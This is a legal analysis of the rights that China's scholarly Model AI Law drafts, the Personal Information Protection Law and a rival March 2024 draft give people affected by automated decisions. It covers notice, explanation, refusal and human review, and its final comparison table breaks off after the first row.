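# The rights of users and affected individuals in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law

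## The two texts and the people they protect

The Model AI Law is a draft statute on artificial intelligence that a group of Chinese legal scholars wrote as a proposal for China's legislators. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, leads the group. The draft has no legal force. It covers the development, provision and use of AI, and some of its articles would let people demand notice that they are dealing with a machine, an explanation, or compensation from the companies behind an AI system. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since 1 November 2021, already gives people in China comparable rights when a computer program makes decisions from information about them. Whether the draft would add anything for a given person depends a good deal on who counts as a "user" of AI, which is less clear in the text than it first appears.

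### Origin and versions of the draft

Scholars' drafts have a recognised but unreliable role in Chinese lawmaking. When the government announces a law, academics may write a full text of it, and that text sometimes feeds directly into the official draft of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. An early scholars' draft of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) had less visible influence, as Graham Webster recounts in his introduction to an expert forum on the Model AI Law, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. A government office asked a CASS team to work on a privacy law, and the team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the 2021 statute.

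*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, is more positive and credits experts with substantially shaping the PIPL. The two accounts are compatible, since scholars can influence a statute through advice and argument even when their wording is not adopted. But all five authors' names also appear in the list of people who drafted version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, so the authors have some stake in the matter. The draft is better evidence of what a well-connected group of scholars would like than of what the NPC will pass.

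The group has issued four versions: 1.0 on 15 August 2023, 1.1 on 7 September 2023, 2.0 on 16 April 2024 and 3.0 on 29 March 2025. The drafting group has grown since version 1.0, which came from a CASS research project on AI ethics review and regulation. Version 2.0's drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

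Several of the changes in version 2.0 concern individuals. Wang and colleagues report that it added specific obligations for state bodies and platform operators, which make many decisions about people. It also added an expert committee on AI ethics. The public summary of that version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), lists the obligations of developers and providers but does not mention the rights of users.

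In the record that accompanies the English text of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues list "end-user rights clauses" and whistleblower protections among the draft's novel constructs. The user rights clauses are less new than this suggests, because users already had a right to an explanation in version 1.0. The clauses may extend that right or merely gather existing rights in one place. The same record describes a "safe harbor" on liability for generative AI, which could make it harder for people to get compensation. 杨's newspaper report on the launch, *让知产力绽放新质生产力|智能向善的新解法*, highlights different new features, namely ethics governance throughout a system's life and a mechanism for reassessing policy as the technology changes.

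This analysis uses version 1.0 in the English translation that Concordia AI arranged, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The drafters have deposited version 2.0 in Chinese and version 3.0 in English on Zenodo, and the numbering or wording of articles may differ in those versions.

### The negative list

The draft's main regulatory tool, from version 1.0 through 3.0, is a "negative list" of higher-risk AI products and services. Developers and providers would need a government permit for anything on the list. For everything else, providers would only file information with the authorities. A national AI authority would write the list and update it periodically (Article 23), and would have to publish it at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73).

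Nobody can yet tell which systems would be on the list. Under Article 23, that would depend on how important the AI is to economic and social development, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained and used it. The possible harms include harm to individuals' rights and interests. But the test focuses on sabotage and misuse, so it does not clearly cover a system that assesses people wrongly while running as its owner intends. In the forum that Webster introduced, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found the draft unclear about which capabilities count as high-risk, and Mingli Shi warned that a broad or vague list could hold back the technology.

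A rival proposal by other Chinese scholars, published in March 2024, used a category of "critical AI" instead of the negative list. Wang and colleagues describe this category as including applications with a significant effect on individual rights. A system that decides who gets credit would fit more obviously in that category than on the negative list.

### Where the official law stands

China had no comprehensive AI statute when these drafts appeared, only separate regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the like. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans as a draft to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The Standing Committee was more cautious. Its own 2024 plan listed only projects on the "healthy development" of AI, for preparatory work.

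The looser wording seems to have prevailed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), a government think tank, reports in its annual survey, *互联网法治研究报告（2025年）* (2025), that both bodies' plans for 2025 included legislation on the healthy development of AI. In December 2025 it recommended that legislators study a high-level AI statute alongside narrower laws on data, algorithms and computing power and on particular uses such as self-driving. This approach would make AI law gradual and piecemeal.

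Academic opinion has moved faster. 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), who edited a symposium in which Zhou Hui took part, observed in *人工智能法* that the scholars' drafts had helped to make AI legislation the mainstream view among academics, though they still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (王, 2026), an article from the CASS Institute of Law, describes China's AI rules as scattered across separate branches of law and calls for a dedicated AI statute in the future.

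### The Personal Information Protection Law

The PIPL, by contrast, is already binding law. Its duties fall on the "personal information handler", which Article 73 defines as an organisation or individual that decides for itself why and how to process personal information. Companies and state bodies can both be handlers. The law does not cover individuals who process information for personal or family affairs. Personal information means recorded information that relates to an identified or identifiable natural person, excluding information that has been properly anonymised.

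Article 73 also defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or assess a person's behaviour, habits or interests, or their financial, health or credit status, and making a decision on that basis. The definition contains no reference to AI, so using a ten-line script to reject every applicant below a certain income is automated decision-making under the PIPL, just as using a neural network would be.

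In two ways, the PIPL is narrower than the Model AI Law would be. First, it applies only to the processing of personal information. If an AI lift controller miscalculates a load and injures a passenger, it may have processed no personal information, in which case the PIPL would not protect the passenger. The Model AI Law would still cover the system. Second, the PIPL protects only natural persons. A small company that loses its credit line because of an algorithm has no claim of its own under the PIPL, though its owner may have one if the bank also assessed the owner's finances. Under the Model AI Law, an organisation can be a user and have a user's rights.

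### Who holds the rights

Article 71 of version 1.0 defines three roles. A developer only researches and builds AI, for example by designing algorithms or training models. A provider offers AI, or technical support for it, commercially or to the public. A firm that trains a model and also sells it is therefore a provider, not a developer. A user is an individual or organisation that uses AI in accordance with its nature and purpose.

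The article does not define an affected individual, meaning a person whose interests an AI system affects, whether or not that person operates it. The term still appears in the article on damages, and different terms appear elsewhere.

| Subject | Article of 1.0 | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and queries to the regulator about negative-list AI | 31, 32 | Any individual or organisation |
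| Notice of a security incident | 34 | Users |
| Notice that one is dealing with AI | 35 | Natural persons who interact with it |
| Information before use | 35 | Users |
| Explanation of a decision | 36 | Users |
| Deletion of personal information when a service ends | 48 | Users |
| Damages | 66 | Users, and affected individuals or organisations |

Article 36 creates a right to an explanation when an AI product or service has a large impact on the rights and interests of *individuals*, but it gives that right to the *user*. The user and the affected individual will often be the same person. When they are not, the article oddly gives the affected individual no right to demand an explanation.

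Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, runs a loan application through it and refuses the loan because of the score. The software company is a provider, and the bank is a user because it uses the system for the purpose it was sold for. The applicant, who neither sold nor operated the system, is arguably not a provider or a user. Read literally, Article 36 therefore gives the bank a right when the applicant is harmed. The bank could ask the software company how the system reached its decision, but nothing in Article 36 would oblige the bank to pass the answer on to the applicant.

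On paper, the same applicant is in a much better position under the PIPL. The bank is the handler because it decided to process the applicant's financial records and how to do so. If the decision has a major influence on the applicant's rights and interests, the applicant can demand an explanation directly from the bank and refuse a decision made by a program alone, whoever wrote the software. The software company may be no more than an entrusted party, which processes information on the bank's behalf. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird who contributed to the same forum, expected the mismatch between entrusted processors under the PIPL and the roles in the draft to raise new questions when companies divide liability in their contracts. He added that, to his knowledge, the PIPL's provisions on harmful automated decisions had not been enforced as of 2023.

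The draft can also be read more generously. If the applicant opened the bank's app, typed in an income and received an answer within seconds, it is reasonable to say that the applicant used an AI system. The bank offers that system to the public for profit, which is close to the definition of a provider, and Article 71 does not require a provider to have built what it offers. The definition of AI also includes "service provision interfaces", so the app itself may be part of the AI. On this reading, there is no gap, because the applicant is a user and the bank is a provider that owes an explanation.

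A sympathetic court might accept this reading, but it has problems. An applicant who fills in a paper form at a branch has not used the system, even if a clerk enters the details into it. Nor has a guarantor whose record the bank scores without any contact. The right to an explanation would then depend on the design of the bank's front end, although the harm is identical. The wording of Article 66 also counts against this reading. It refers to users *or* affected individuals, which suggests that the drafters did not already think of affected individuals as users.

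The European Union's AI Act avoids the difficulty. Under Article 86, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, "any affected person" subject to certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output has the right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the system to decide. In the loan example, the deployer is the bank.

Version 3.0 appears to keep version 1.0's definition of user. 刘 and 马 (2025) quote the 3.0 definition in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, an article on the duties of people who use generative AI, published in Shandong University's journal, and it matches 1.0 word for word. Their own usage fits the literal reading. The professional users they have in mind are large companies, courts and medical institutions, and they call the person on the receiving end the counterparty to the service. They base that person's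 rights against a business that uses AI on consumer law and the PIPL, under which the business may be a handler that owes an explanation.

刘 and 马 also report that 3.0 does not apply to personal or household use of AI. Read broadly, this exception could strip a consumer who uses a chatbot at home of the draft's user rights. 刘 and 马 instead treat it as relief from duties, and criticise it as too generous because ordinary people with deepfake tools can do serious harm to others. Their reading fits better with a draft whose authors advertise end-user rights. Even on that reading, the loan applicant would still need the new clauses to cover people who never operated the system.

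## Being informed and receiving an explanation

Article 35 of version 1.0 of the Model AI Law would require companies to tell people, without waiting for a request, that an AI system is involved and how it works in general. Article 36 would let users demand an explanation of a particular result. The PIPL has rough counterparts to these duties, but they apply to personal information rather than AI.

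Article 6 sets out a general principle that everyone who develops, provides or uses AI must be open and transparent. The Chinese text also requires them to take necessary measures to explain the purpose, principles and effects of the AI they develop or use, a duty that DigiChina's published English translation omits. The duty covers users too, so a bank that runs a purchased credit-scoring system would have to explain it. But Article 6 does not specify to whom, when or in how much detail, and the draft's general fines apply only to breaches of Articles 34 to 51. A court might use the principle to interpret the later articles, but a customer who wants an explanation could do little with it.

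### Notice that AI is in use

Under Article 35, a provider whose AI service interacts with natural persons must tell them, concisely and clearly, that they are dealing with AI before they start using it. The provider can skip the notice if this is obvious from the setting. For example, an app called "AI Tutor" does not need a notice, but a pharmacy phone line answered by a fluent synthetic voice does.

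The wording is slightly muddled because the provider must give notice before the *user* starts using the AI, but the notice goes to the *natural persons* who interact with it. If a pharmacy bought its AI phone system from a software company, the pharmacy is a user and may have switched the system on months before anyone calls. The sensible reading is that each caller gets notice at the start of the call. It is less clear whether the duty to arrange this falls on the software company, or on the pharmacy if offering the phone service to the public makes it a provider too.

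Article 35 also protects people who encounter synthetic media without ever interacting with the system that made it. Providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, voices, images and video, must label the results prominently in accordance with national rules. 刘 and 马 explain that China's existing deep synthesis regulation makes providers prominently label certain services, such as simulated human conversation and tools that alter a person's identifying features. For much other synthetic content, the regulation lets users decide whether to add a label, although a later measure requires them to label what they upload to online platforms. Article 35 would add little to these rules because it defers to them.

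刘 and 马 also find a duty of notice in existing consumer law. They argue that a business that serves customers with generative AI must disclose this at the first interaction, because consumers have a right to know the true facts about a service. If they are right, the pharmacy's callers may already have a claim to notice. But they infer the duty from general provisions, so a business could dispute it. Article 35 would be a modest improvement because it would state the duty outright.

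Article 35 does not protect people whom a system assesses in the background. Suppose an employer uses software to rank every CV it receives by email. The applicants do not interact with the software in any ordinary sense, so nobody would have to tell them about it, even if a low ranking ends their chances. The same is true if a lender uses software to assess a loan application made on paper. This is a serious omission, because people are least likely to find out about systems they never see.

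The PIPL protects these applicants better. Article 17, as translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), requires a handler to notify individuals before it processes their information, whether or not they ever touch the system. The notice must include:

- the handler's name and contact details;
- the purpose and method of processing, the kinds of information involved and how long the handler will keep them;
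- how individuals can exercise their rights under the law.

Article 30 adds that a handler of sensitive information, which includes medical and financial account data, must explain why the processing is necessary and how it affects the person. A bank that scores applicants on their account records would usually have to give this explanation.

Still, Article 17 does not expressly require the handler to reveal that a program will make the decision. An employer might write only that it processes CVs "to assess suitability". The best argument against this practice combines the duty to state the method of processing with the first paragraph of Article 24, which requires handlers to guarantee the transparency of automated decision-making. A decision process is hardly transparent if the people affected do not know it exists. A draft national standard of August 2023 would have made the point more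 concrete, since it included guidelines on informing individuals about automated decisions that use their personal information (Mok, 2023, *Secretariat of the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Information Security Technology*).

Article 18 of the PIPL exempts handlers from the duty to give notice where another law requires confidentiality or makes notice unnecessary, and lets them delay notice in an emergency. Article 35 also exempts state bodies where notice would impede their statutory duties. The exception for state bodies matters more because China has no separate regime for automated administrative decisions. Xixin Wang notes in *THE LEGAL SYSTEMS SELECTED FOR COMPARISON* that no national legislation even defines them. The exception does not remove the right to an explanation under Article 24, but people who are never told that a welfare office has scored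 them are unlikely to ask why their score was low.

### General information about a system

Article 35 of the draft would also require providers to give users general information about an AI product or service before they start using it. This would cover its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism, its permit or filing details, and the user's rights and remedies. Developers would have to help providers comply.

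Providers must also make sure that minors, older people and disabled people can understand this information. On paper, this goes further than the PIPL, which requires clear language for everyone and special processing rules for children under 14, but does not mention older or disabled people in its notice rules. However, providers may take into account the setting, the audience and the industry's level of technology, and a company could cite these factors to defend a poor interface.

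Services that use recommendation algorithms already have part of this duty. Since March 2022, they have had to tell users the basic logic of their recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), three lawyers at Han Kun. The rule applies to news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping, among other things. Article 35 would extend something similar to AI in general.

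If "user" is read literally, the bank is the user in the loan example, so the software company would have to describe the scoring system to the bank. The applicant would get only the PIPL notice, which covers what the bank does with the applicant's data and does not have to describe the model in as much detail.

Even people with a right to this information may not notice it. Hunter Dorwart, in Webster and Zhou's forum, expected companies to be able to put the draft's transparency disclosures in their existing privacy policies. The PIPL already allows handlers to give notice through published processing rules, as long as these are easy to read and store. Using existing policies would keep costs down, but many people accept such documents without reading them. The notice that a person is talking to a machine would be harder to miss, since it has to be concise and come before the interaction.

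### The right to ask for an explanation

Article 36 of the draft and the third paragraph of Article 24 of the PIPL both let people ask for an explanation when the stakes are high. Article 48 of the PIPL gives a weaker right that applies whatever the stakes.

| | Model AI Law 1.0, Art. 36 | PIPL, Art. 24 | PIPL, Art. 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A user, including an organisation | The individual whom the decision concerns | An individual whose information the handler processes |
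| Who must answer | The provider, with the developer's help | The handler | The handler |
| Threshold | The product or service has a major impact on individuals' rights and interests | The decision has a major influence on the individual's rights and interests | None |
| Must personal information be involved? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must a program decide alone? | No | Not expressly | No |
| Subject of the explanation | The process and method of decision, "and so on" | Not specified | The rules for processing personal information |
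| Stated qualifiers | Risk, setting and the industry's technical level | None | None |

Article 36 of the Model Law and Article 24 of the PIPL use the same Chinese phrase for a major impact, and neither law defines it. Article 36 requires the *product or service* to have that impact, while Article 24 requires the *decision* to have it. A user could therefore argue that a credit-scoring system as a whole has a major impact on individuals and demand an explanation of even a minor result. A small company that loses its credit line could make the same argument if the system also scores individuals. Under the PIPL, an individual must show that the particular decision had a major impact on them.

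刘 and 马 suggest defining the PIPL's threshold by how risky the use is. They would count systems that affect access to education and vocational training, employment and the management of workers, or social benefits. Their list does not mention loans. Refusing someone a mortgage would surely meet the threshold, but refusing an instalment plan for headphones probably would not.

Article 36 is most useful where the AI uses no personal information. Suppose a farmer pays for a system that recommends planting dates from soil and weather data, and its bad advice ruins the harvest. The farmer is a user and has suffered a serious loss, so the provider would owe an explanation. The PIPL would not help, because soil and weather data are not normally personal information.

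The draft would also avoid a dispute about human involvement. In Article 24 of the PIPL, the word "solely" limits the right to refuse a decision but not the right to an explanation. A person can therefore argue for an explanation even if an employee signed off on the result. But the PIPL defines automated decision-making as a program assessing someone *and* making a decision. If a loan officer weighed the score together with an interview, the bank could argue that the officer made the decision and that Article 24 does not apply. That argument would fail under Article 36 of the draft, because the draft's definition of AI includes systems that only predict or recommend.

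Article 36 is vague about what the provider must do. The user may demand an explanation of how the product makes decisions, but the provider's duty is to give timely "feedback" on the demand, and the draft sets no deadline in days. In doing so, the provider may consider the risk, the setting and the industry's level of technology. These factors affect how good an answer it must give, but not who can ask or when. A company that uses a complex neural network might reply that nobody in the industry can fully explain such models. Article 24 contains no such excuse, although a court might well read some allowance for technical limits into it.

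If the explanation is unreasonable, the user may complain. This implies that a company's explanation must meet some standard of quality to satisfy Article 36. The article does not name the body that would hear the complaint.

Article 36 requires developers to help providers answer. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, welcomed this because it would stop developers from using contract terms or business secrets to escape responsibility. The text gives this view some support, because Article 38, on risk records, makes the developer's cooperation subject to the protection of trade secrets, while Article 36 does not. A developer could still invoke the general duty to protect trade secrets in Article 14.

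This duty to help could matter a good deal in the loan example. Under the PIPL, the bank must explain its decision to the refused applicant, but it may not understand the decision itself. If the software company processes the applicant's data on the bank's behalf, Article 59 of the PIPL already obliges it to assist the bank. But if it only sold the bank a program that runs on the bank's own computers, it may process no personal information and owe no assistance under the PIPL. Article 36 would fill this gap, since the bank, as a user, could demand an explanation from the software company and use it to answer the applicant. So even on the literal reading, the draft could help the applicant indirectly, if the PIPL right against the bank works in practice.

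Article 48 of the PIPL would help the applicant less. It entitles individuals to an explanation of the rules for processing their information, such as which records the bank collects and why, but not to an explanation of a decision. However, the applicant would not need to prove a major impact to use it. Under Article 45, the applicant can also obtain a copy of the information, subject to some exceptions, and check it for mistakes.

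The public summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* gives no sign of a change to these rules. Version 3.0 may have changed them. Zhou and colleagues present its end-user rights clauses as a sign of growing concern with "procedural justice", which suggests that the clauses have something to do with explanations.

### Reasons for a result or an account of the system

Neither law makes clear whether people can demand the reasons for their own result or only a description of how the system works. Suppose the bank's system adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 600. A description might be that the system considers income, debt and repayment history, and that repayment history counts most. The reasons for a refusal might be that the applicant scored 570 after losing 40 points for two late payments in March. If those late payments were somebody else's, an applicant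 given only the description could not discover the mistake from it.

The wording of the PIPL favours giving people reasons for the individual decision. The right in Article 24 arises when a decision seriously affects a particular person, so it is natural to read it as a right to have that decision explained. Article 48 already entitles people to an explanation of the general rules, and Article 24 would add little if it only required another. The wording of Article 36 of the draft favours a general explanation more, because it refers to the process and method by which a product or service makes decisions. The words "and so on" leave room for individual reasons, but a provider could reasonably argue that it need not give them.

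Chinese scholars have not settled what an explanation should contain. *算法透明层次论* (安, 2023), an article on the levels of algorithmic transparency, criticises Article 24 as too general and abstract, with key questions unanswered. 刘 and 马 are more specific. They suggest that a handler might disclose the parameter weights, formulas and expected results behind a ranking or recommendation. They want an explanation that an ordinary person can understand, and reject demands for the full source code, which would expose trade secrets and mean nothing to most people. They also cite Ding Xiaodong, who bases the right to an explanation on communication and trust between the individual and the handler.

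The list of disclosures suits a points system, because an applicant with the weights, the formula and a copy of the data could recalculate the score. It doesn't suit a large neural network, whose millions of weights would be no more use to the applicant than source code. If the aim is for ordinary people to understand the decision, the bank should explain which facts about the applicant made the difference, whatever kind of model it uses.

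Explaining a decision is often technically possible. 安 distinguishes transparency built into a model from transparency that engineers achieve afterwards. A points table is simple enough to read directly. With a more opaque model, engineers can change one input at a time and see which change would have turned a refusal into an approval. The result only approximates the model's behaviour, but it may be enough to reveal a mistake or show the applicant what to improve. As such methods become routine, providers should find it harder to use the "industry's technical level" in Article 36 as an excuse for not giving an explanation, and users should be better able to rely on it when they request one.

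The answer also depends on what explanations are for. If they serve only to improve systems and prove that they work properly, an expert audit might be more effective than explaining decisions to thousands of customers. 安 argues that transparency has value beyond these practical uses because it builds trust, keeps algorithmic power in check and protects human dignity. On this view, a person has a claim to an explanation even when an auditor has approved the system.

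A Chinese court has already required something close to individual reasons, though not under Article 24. The case is one of eight that the Beijing Internet Court published in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). A platform user surnamed Tang posted a comment of just over 200 characters about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform's algorithm flagged the comment as unlabelled AI-generated text, and the platform hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI, appealed to the platform without success, and sued for breach of contract.

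The court accepted that the platform could use an algorithm to check posts. It would normally expect a user to produce some evidence of human authorship, such as a draft, but it found this unrealistic for a comment written on the spot. The platform controlled both the algorithm and the decision based on it, so it had to prove or explain its conclusion. The platform submitted the algorithm's official filing information, but the court could not confirm that this was relevant to the dispute. The platform had also relied on a human reviewer who looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a test the court considered unscientific and unpersuasive. The court ordered the platform to restore the comment and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed but then withdrew, so the judgment stands.

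The court's reasoning suggests that general information cannot replace an explanation of the result. Article 35 of the draft would have providers give users filing details, among other things, in advance, but such details did not help the platform justify its treatment of Tang. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify refusing an applicant by citing its supplier's filing number.

But the applicant could not simply rely on this judgment. According to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* (2025), "typical cases" of this kind guide courts without binding them. Tang also had a contract with the platform, whereas a rejected loan applicant has no loan contract to enforce. Unless the terms of the bank's app impose a similar duty, the applicant would have to persuade a court to read one into Article 24.

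## Refusing an automated decision and reaching a human

A loan applicant who learns why a bank's program refused them may still want a person to reconsider the case. The Personal Information Protection Law lets individuals refuse some decisions that a program makes alone, but does not specify what must happen next. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law contains no such right, and would require human control over AI only as a general principle and as a safety duty on some providers. A rival draft by scholars from March 2024 would go further than either by letting people demand a new decision with a human involved.

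### Declining, rejecting and review

"Opting out of AI" can mean declining to deal with an AI system at all, for example by asking a bank to assess a loan application by hand. It can also mean rejecting a decision after the system has made it, or seeking human review by someone with the power to change the result. For machines in operation, the equivalent of review is takeover, as when a remote operator stops a driverless bus.

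Having one of these powers does not guarantee the others. A customer who declines automated scoring may get no service at all, and an applicant who rejects an automated refusal still has no loan. A bank could also have a person carefully review every refusal without letting anyone opt out of the scoring.

The PIPL has no general right to decline AI, and the nearest equivalent is control over personal information. Individuals can restrict or refuse the processing of their information unless the law provides otherwise (Article 44), and can withdraw consent (Article 15). Under Article 16, a handler may not withhold a service because someone has refused processing or withdrawn consent, unless it needs the information to provide the service. A lender can easily rely on this exception, since it can hardly assess a loan without financial records. These rights also concern the information rather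 than the method of assessment, so they do not oblige the lender to offer a manual process.

Contract law sometimes gives people grounds to insist on a human. 刘 and 马 accept that people are in principle free to use generative AI in their work, but note that the nature of a contract may require them to do the work personally. Someone who hires a particular counsellor could therefore object to receiving a chatbot's advice. A borrower could rarely make the same argument, because few people choose a bank for a particular loan officer's judgment.

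### The right to refuse under the PIPL

The main right is in the third paragraph of Article 24. An individual may refuse to let the handler make a decision solely by automated means if the decision has a major influence on the individual's rights and interests. The right does not cover trivial decisions, even fully automated ones, or major decisions in which an employee took a real part.

It is less clear when a person can object. The text refers to a decision that already has a major influence, which suggests that the person objects afterwards. But the right is to refuse the handler's *making* of decisions in this way, which would also cover an objection in advance. The broader reading seems better, since it would be odd to make an applicant wait for a harmful result before objecting to the method. In practice most people will object late, because they will not know about the program until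 they have been turned down.

The right to refuse an automated decision is stronger against decisions that take something away than against decisions that withhold something. If a delivery platform's program suspends a courier's account, and the courier's refusal means the platform can no longer rely on that decision, the natural consequence is that the account reopens, at least until a person has considered the matter. If a bank's program denies a loan, cancelling the decision still leaves the applicant without one.

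Article 24 does not require the handler to decide again. It sets no deadline and does not mention a human reviewer. The bank might give the file to a loan officer, or it might close the application and argue that nobody has a right to a loan. The applicant could respond that "solely" implies some other way of deciding, and that a right to refuse would be nearly worthless if using it ended the application. I find the applicant's argument more persuasive as a reading of the article's purpose, but a court that gave more weight to freedom of contract could reject it.

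The applicant would have a stronger case against a state body. If a welfare office must by law rule on every claim, it must still do so after the claimant refuses the program's decision, so an official would have to take over. *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* (2025), an article on the refusal right in public administration, nonetheless calls the clause crude and inflexible. It recommends widening the situations where the right applies and defining what counts as a major impact. It rejects both an outright ban on automated decisions and a pure individual right, and favours a less adversarial middle course.

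The second paragraph of Article 24 has a separate rule for marketing. A handler that uses automated decision-making to push information or sell to individuals must also offer an option that does not target their personal characteristics, or give them a convenient way to refuse. This rule applies even if the marketing has no major impact on the individual or an employee helped plan the campaign. The word "or" appears to leave the choice to the handler. A shopping app could comply by letting customers replace personal recommendations with a list of bestsellers, while still showing them advertisements.

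This rule is easier to use than the right to refuse a major decision, because the law describes what the company must provide. It is also much cheaper for the company, since a bestseller list needs no human judgment.

### When a program decides "solely"

Suppose the bank has a loan officer approve each of the program's recommendations, and the officer does so without opening the files. On a formal reading, the decision is not solely automated because an employee approved it, but on a substantive reading it is, because the employee contributed nothing to the result.

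The substantive reading is better, because otherwise any company could defeat the right by hiring one person to press a button. British regulators take a similar view of their own law, which also distinguishes solely automated decisions. According to *Automated decision-making and explainability* (2025), on the lawyer's blog Terms.Law, their guidance requires a human who has the real authority, time and information to challenge the model's output. That guidance does not bind a Chinese court, but its reasoning is easy to apply here.

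Harder cases lie in between. An officer might read every file and still follow the program every time, either because the officer defers to it or because the program is good. Another officer might often disagree with the program but need a manager's permission to depart from its score. The best test is probably whether the officer could have changed the result and considered doing so.

An applicant would struggle to prove any of this from outside. The useful evidence is in the bank's records: how long the officer had each file open, what the officer could see, and how often officers overrode the program. An officer who signs off 600 files in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. The applicant could ask about the officer's role when demanding an explanation, and a court could reasonably expect the bank to answer, since only the bank has the records.

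Article 24 does not specify what human involvement must consist of. A technical standard could settle some of the open questions by stating what a reviewer must see and be able to do. The August 2023 draft standard's guidelines on informing individuals would at least help people learn that there is an automated decision they can refuse.

### Human control in the Model AI Law

Article 4 of version 1.0 would require everyone who develops, provides or uses AI to ensure "that humans can continuously supervise and control AI" (DigiChina's translation). The Chinese word translated as "humans", 人类, means humankind. The principle is that people in general should stay in charge of machines, so a bank could satisfy it by having its engineers control a system that its customers cannot challenge.

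Article 50(4) more concretely requires providers of AI on the negative list to ensure that humans can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs automatically. Article 25 supports this duty by requiring permit applicants to have specialist staff with knowledge of human supervision.

Article 50(4) would do little for the loan applicant, even if credit scoring were on the list. It requires that someone be able to intervene, but doesn't require anyone to do so when a customer asks. A bank with a working override would comply even if its staff never used it. The article also does not say who may trigger an intervention, so the provider can reserve that choice for its own operators.

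Enforcement would not oblige a provider to reconsider an individual decision either. If a provider had no means of takeover, Article 61 would let the AI authority order corrections and impose penalties, and a person the system injured might also rely on the breach when claiming damages. Article 36 lets users complain only about an unreasonable explanation, so an applicant who receives a clear explanation of a harsh decision has no grounds for complaint under it.

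Version 1.0 would leave the PIPL's refusal right in place, so the applicant would lose nothing. Its lack of a refusal right of its own matters most where the PIPL does not apply. If a marketplace's program removes a small company's listings because of its sales figures, the company cannot use Article 24 of the PIPL, and version 1.0 would give it no right to refuse. Article 22 of version 1.0 encourages state agencies to take the lead in trying out AI in public services, without giving a matching right to the people those services assess.

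The public descriptions of later versions do not show that the drafters added a right of refusal. Zhou Hui outlined version 2.0 chapter by chapter in his contribution to the symposium by 杨, 张 and colleagues. His outline lists a principle of human autonomy and chapters on the duties of developers and providers, but no chapter on users' rights. He also describes turning principles into measures that companies can carry out and regulators can supervise, which helps to explain why the draft relies on duties. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* mentions no right of refusal in its summary. Neither description rules out a single article on the subject.

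A change is more likely in version 3.0. Zhou and colleagues mention its "end-user rights" clauses, but that label alone is not evidence that the clauses include refusal or human review, though they may.

### The rival draft of March 2024

The clearest alternative comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, another unofficial scholars' draft. Its third chapter gathers users' rights in Articles 32 to 40. Article 35 separates the powers that Article 24 of the PIPL runs together:

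- Users may withdraw from AI or refuse to use it, unless it is part of the basic functions of a product or service.
- Individuals and organisations may reject decisions made solely through AI if it may significantly affect their legitimate rights and interests.
- The same individuals and organisations may ask the provider to redo the decision with human participation.

The right to reject a decision does not depend on being a user, so the loan applicant and the company that lost its listings clearly have it. The words "may significantly affect" suggest that people need not wait for harm before rejecting a decision.

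Article 35 directs these requests to the "AI provider", which the draft defines only as someone who provides AI products and services, so it is unclear who must respond. If the provider is the software company, a loan applicant would be asking a business that cannot lend money to redo a lending decision. The right makes sense only if the bank counts as a provider because it offers the automated loan service. Placing the duty on whoever made the decision, as the PIPL does, would have avoided this problem.

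"Human participation" is also a modest standard, since an employee who glances at the file and confirms the score has arguably participated. The exception for basic functions could remove much of the right to decline AI, because a lender can design an instant loan product around automated scoring and then call the scoring a basic function.

Some other articles in the chapter could also help someone facing an automated decision. Article 32 requires reasonable measures against discrimination, including discrimination based on economic capacity. Under Article 33, users would learn how a system works, what its limitations are and how it might affect their rights. Article 34 restricts the use of AI to evaluate a person's finances, health or habits without consent or another lawful basis. Articles 38 and 39, on people with weaker digital skills and on help and training for users, may matter to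 someone who cannot navigate an automated service.

Article 37 instead prohibits employers from punishing or dismissing workers on the basis of AI alone. Workers are protected whether or not they know about the program or object to it. Job applicants whose CVs a program has rejected are less well protected and would have to rely on Article 35.

Article 40 helps people enforce the rights in the chapter. Providers must set up a convenient way to handle requests. If they reject one, they must give reasons within a reasonable period, and the person may then sue. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law grants no right to human review, so it has no equivalent procedure for it.

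Outside the chapter, Zhang and colleagues would require state bodies, courts and medical services to treat AI decisions only as a reference (Articles 69, 70 and 72). People who use judicial AI could also withdraw from it at any time. For public administration, the reference-only requirement comes close to the ban that the 2025 article on the refusal right rejects. Read strictly, the requirement would stop a traffic authority from issuing even a routine speeding fine without an official's decision.

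| Power | PIPL | Model AI Law 1.0 | Draft of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to deal with AI | No general right; opt-out from targeted marketing (Art. 24) | None | Users, unless AI is a basic function (Art. 35) |
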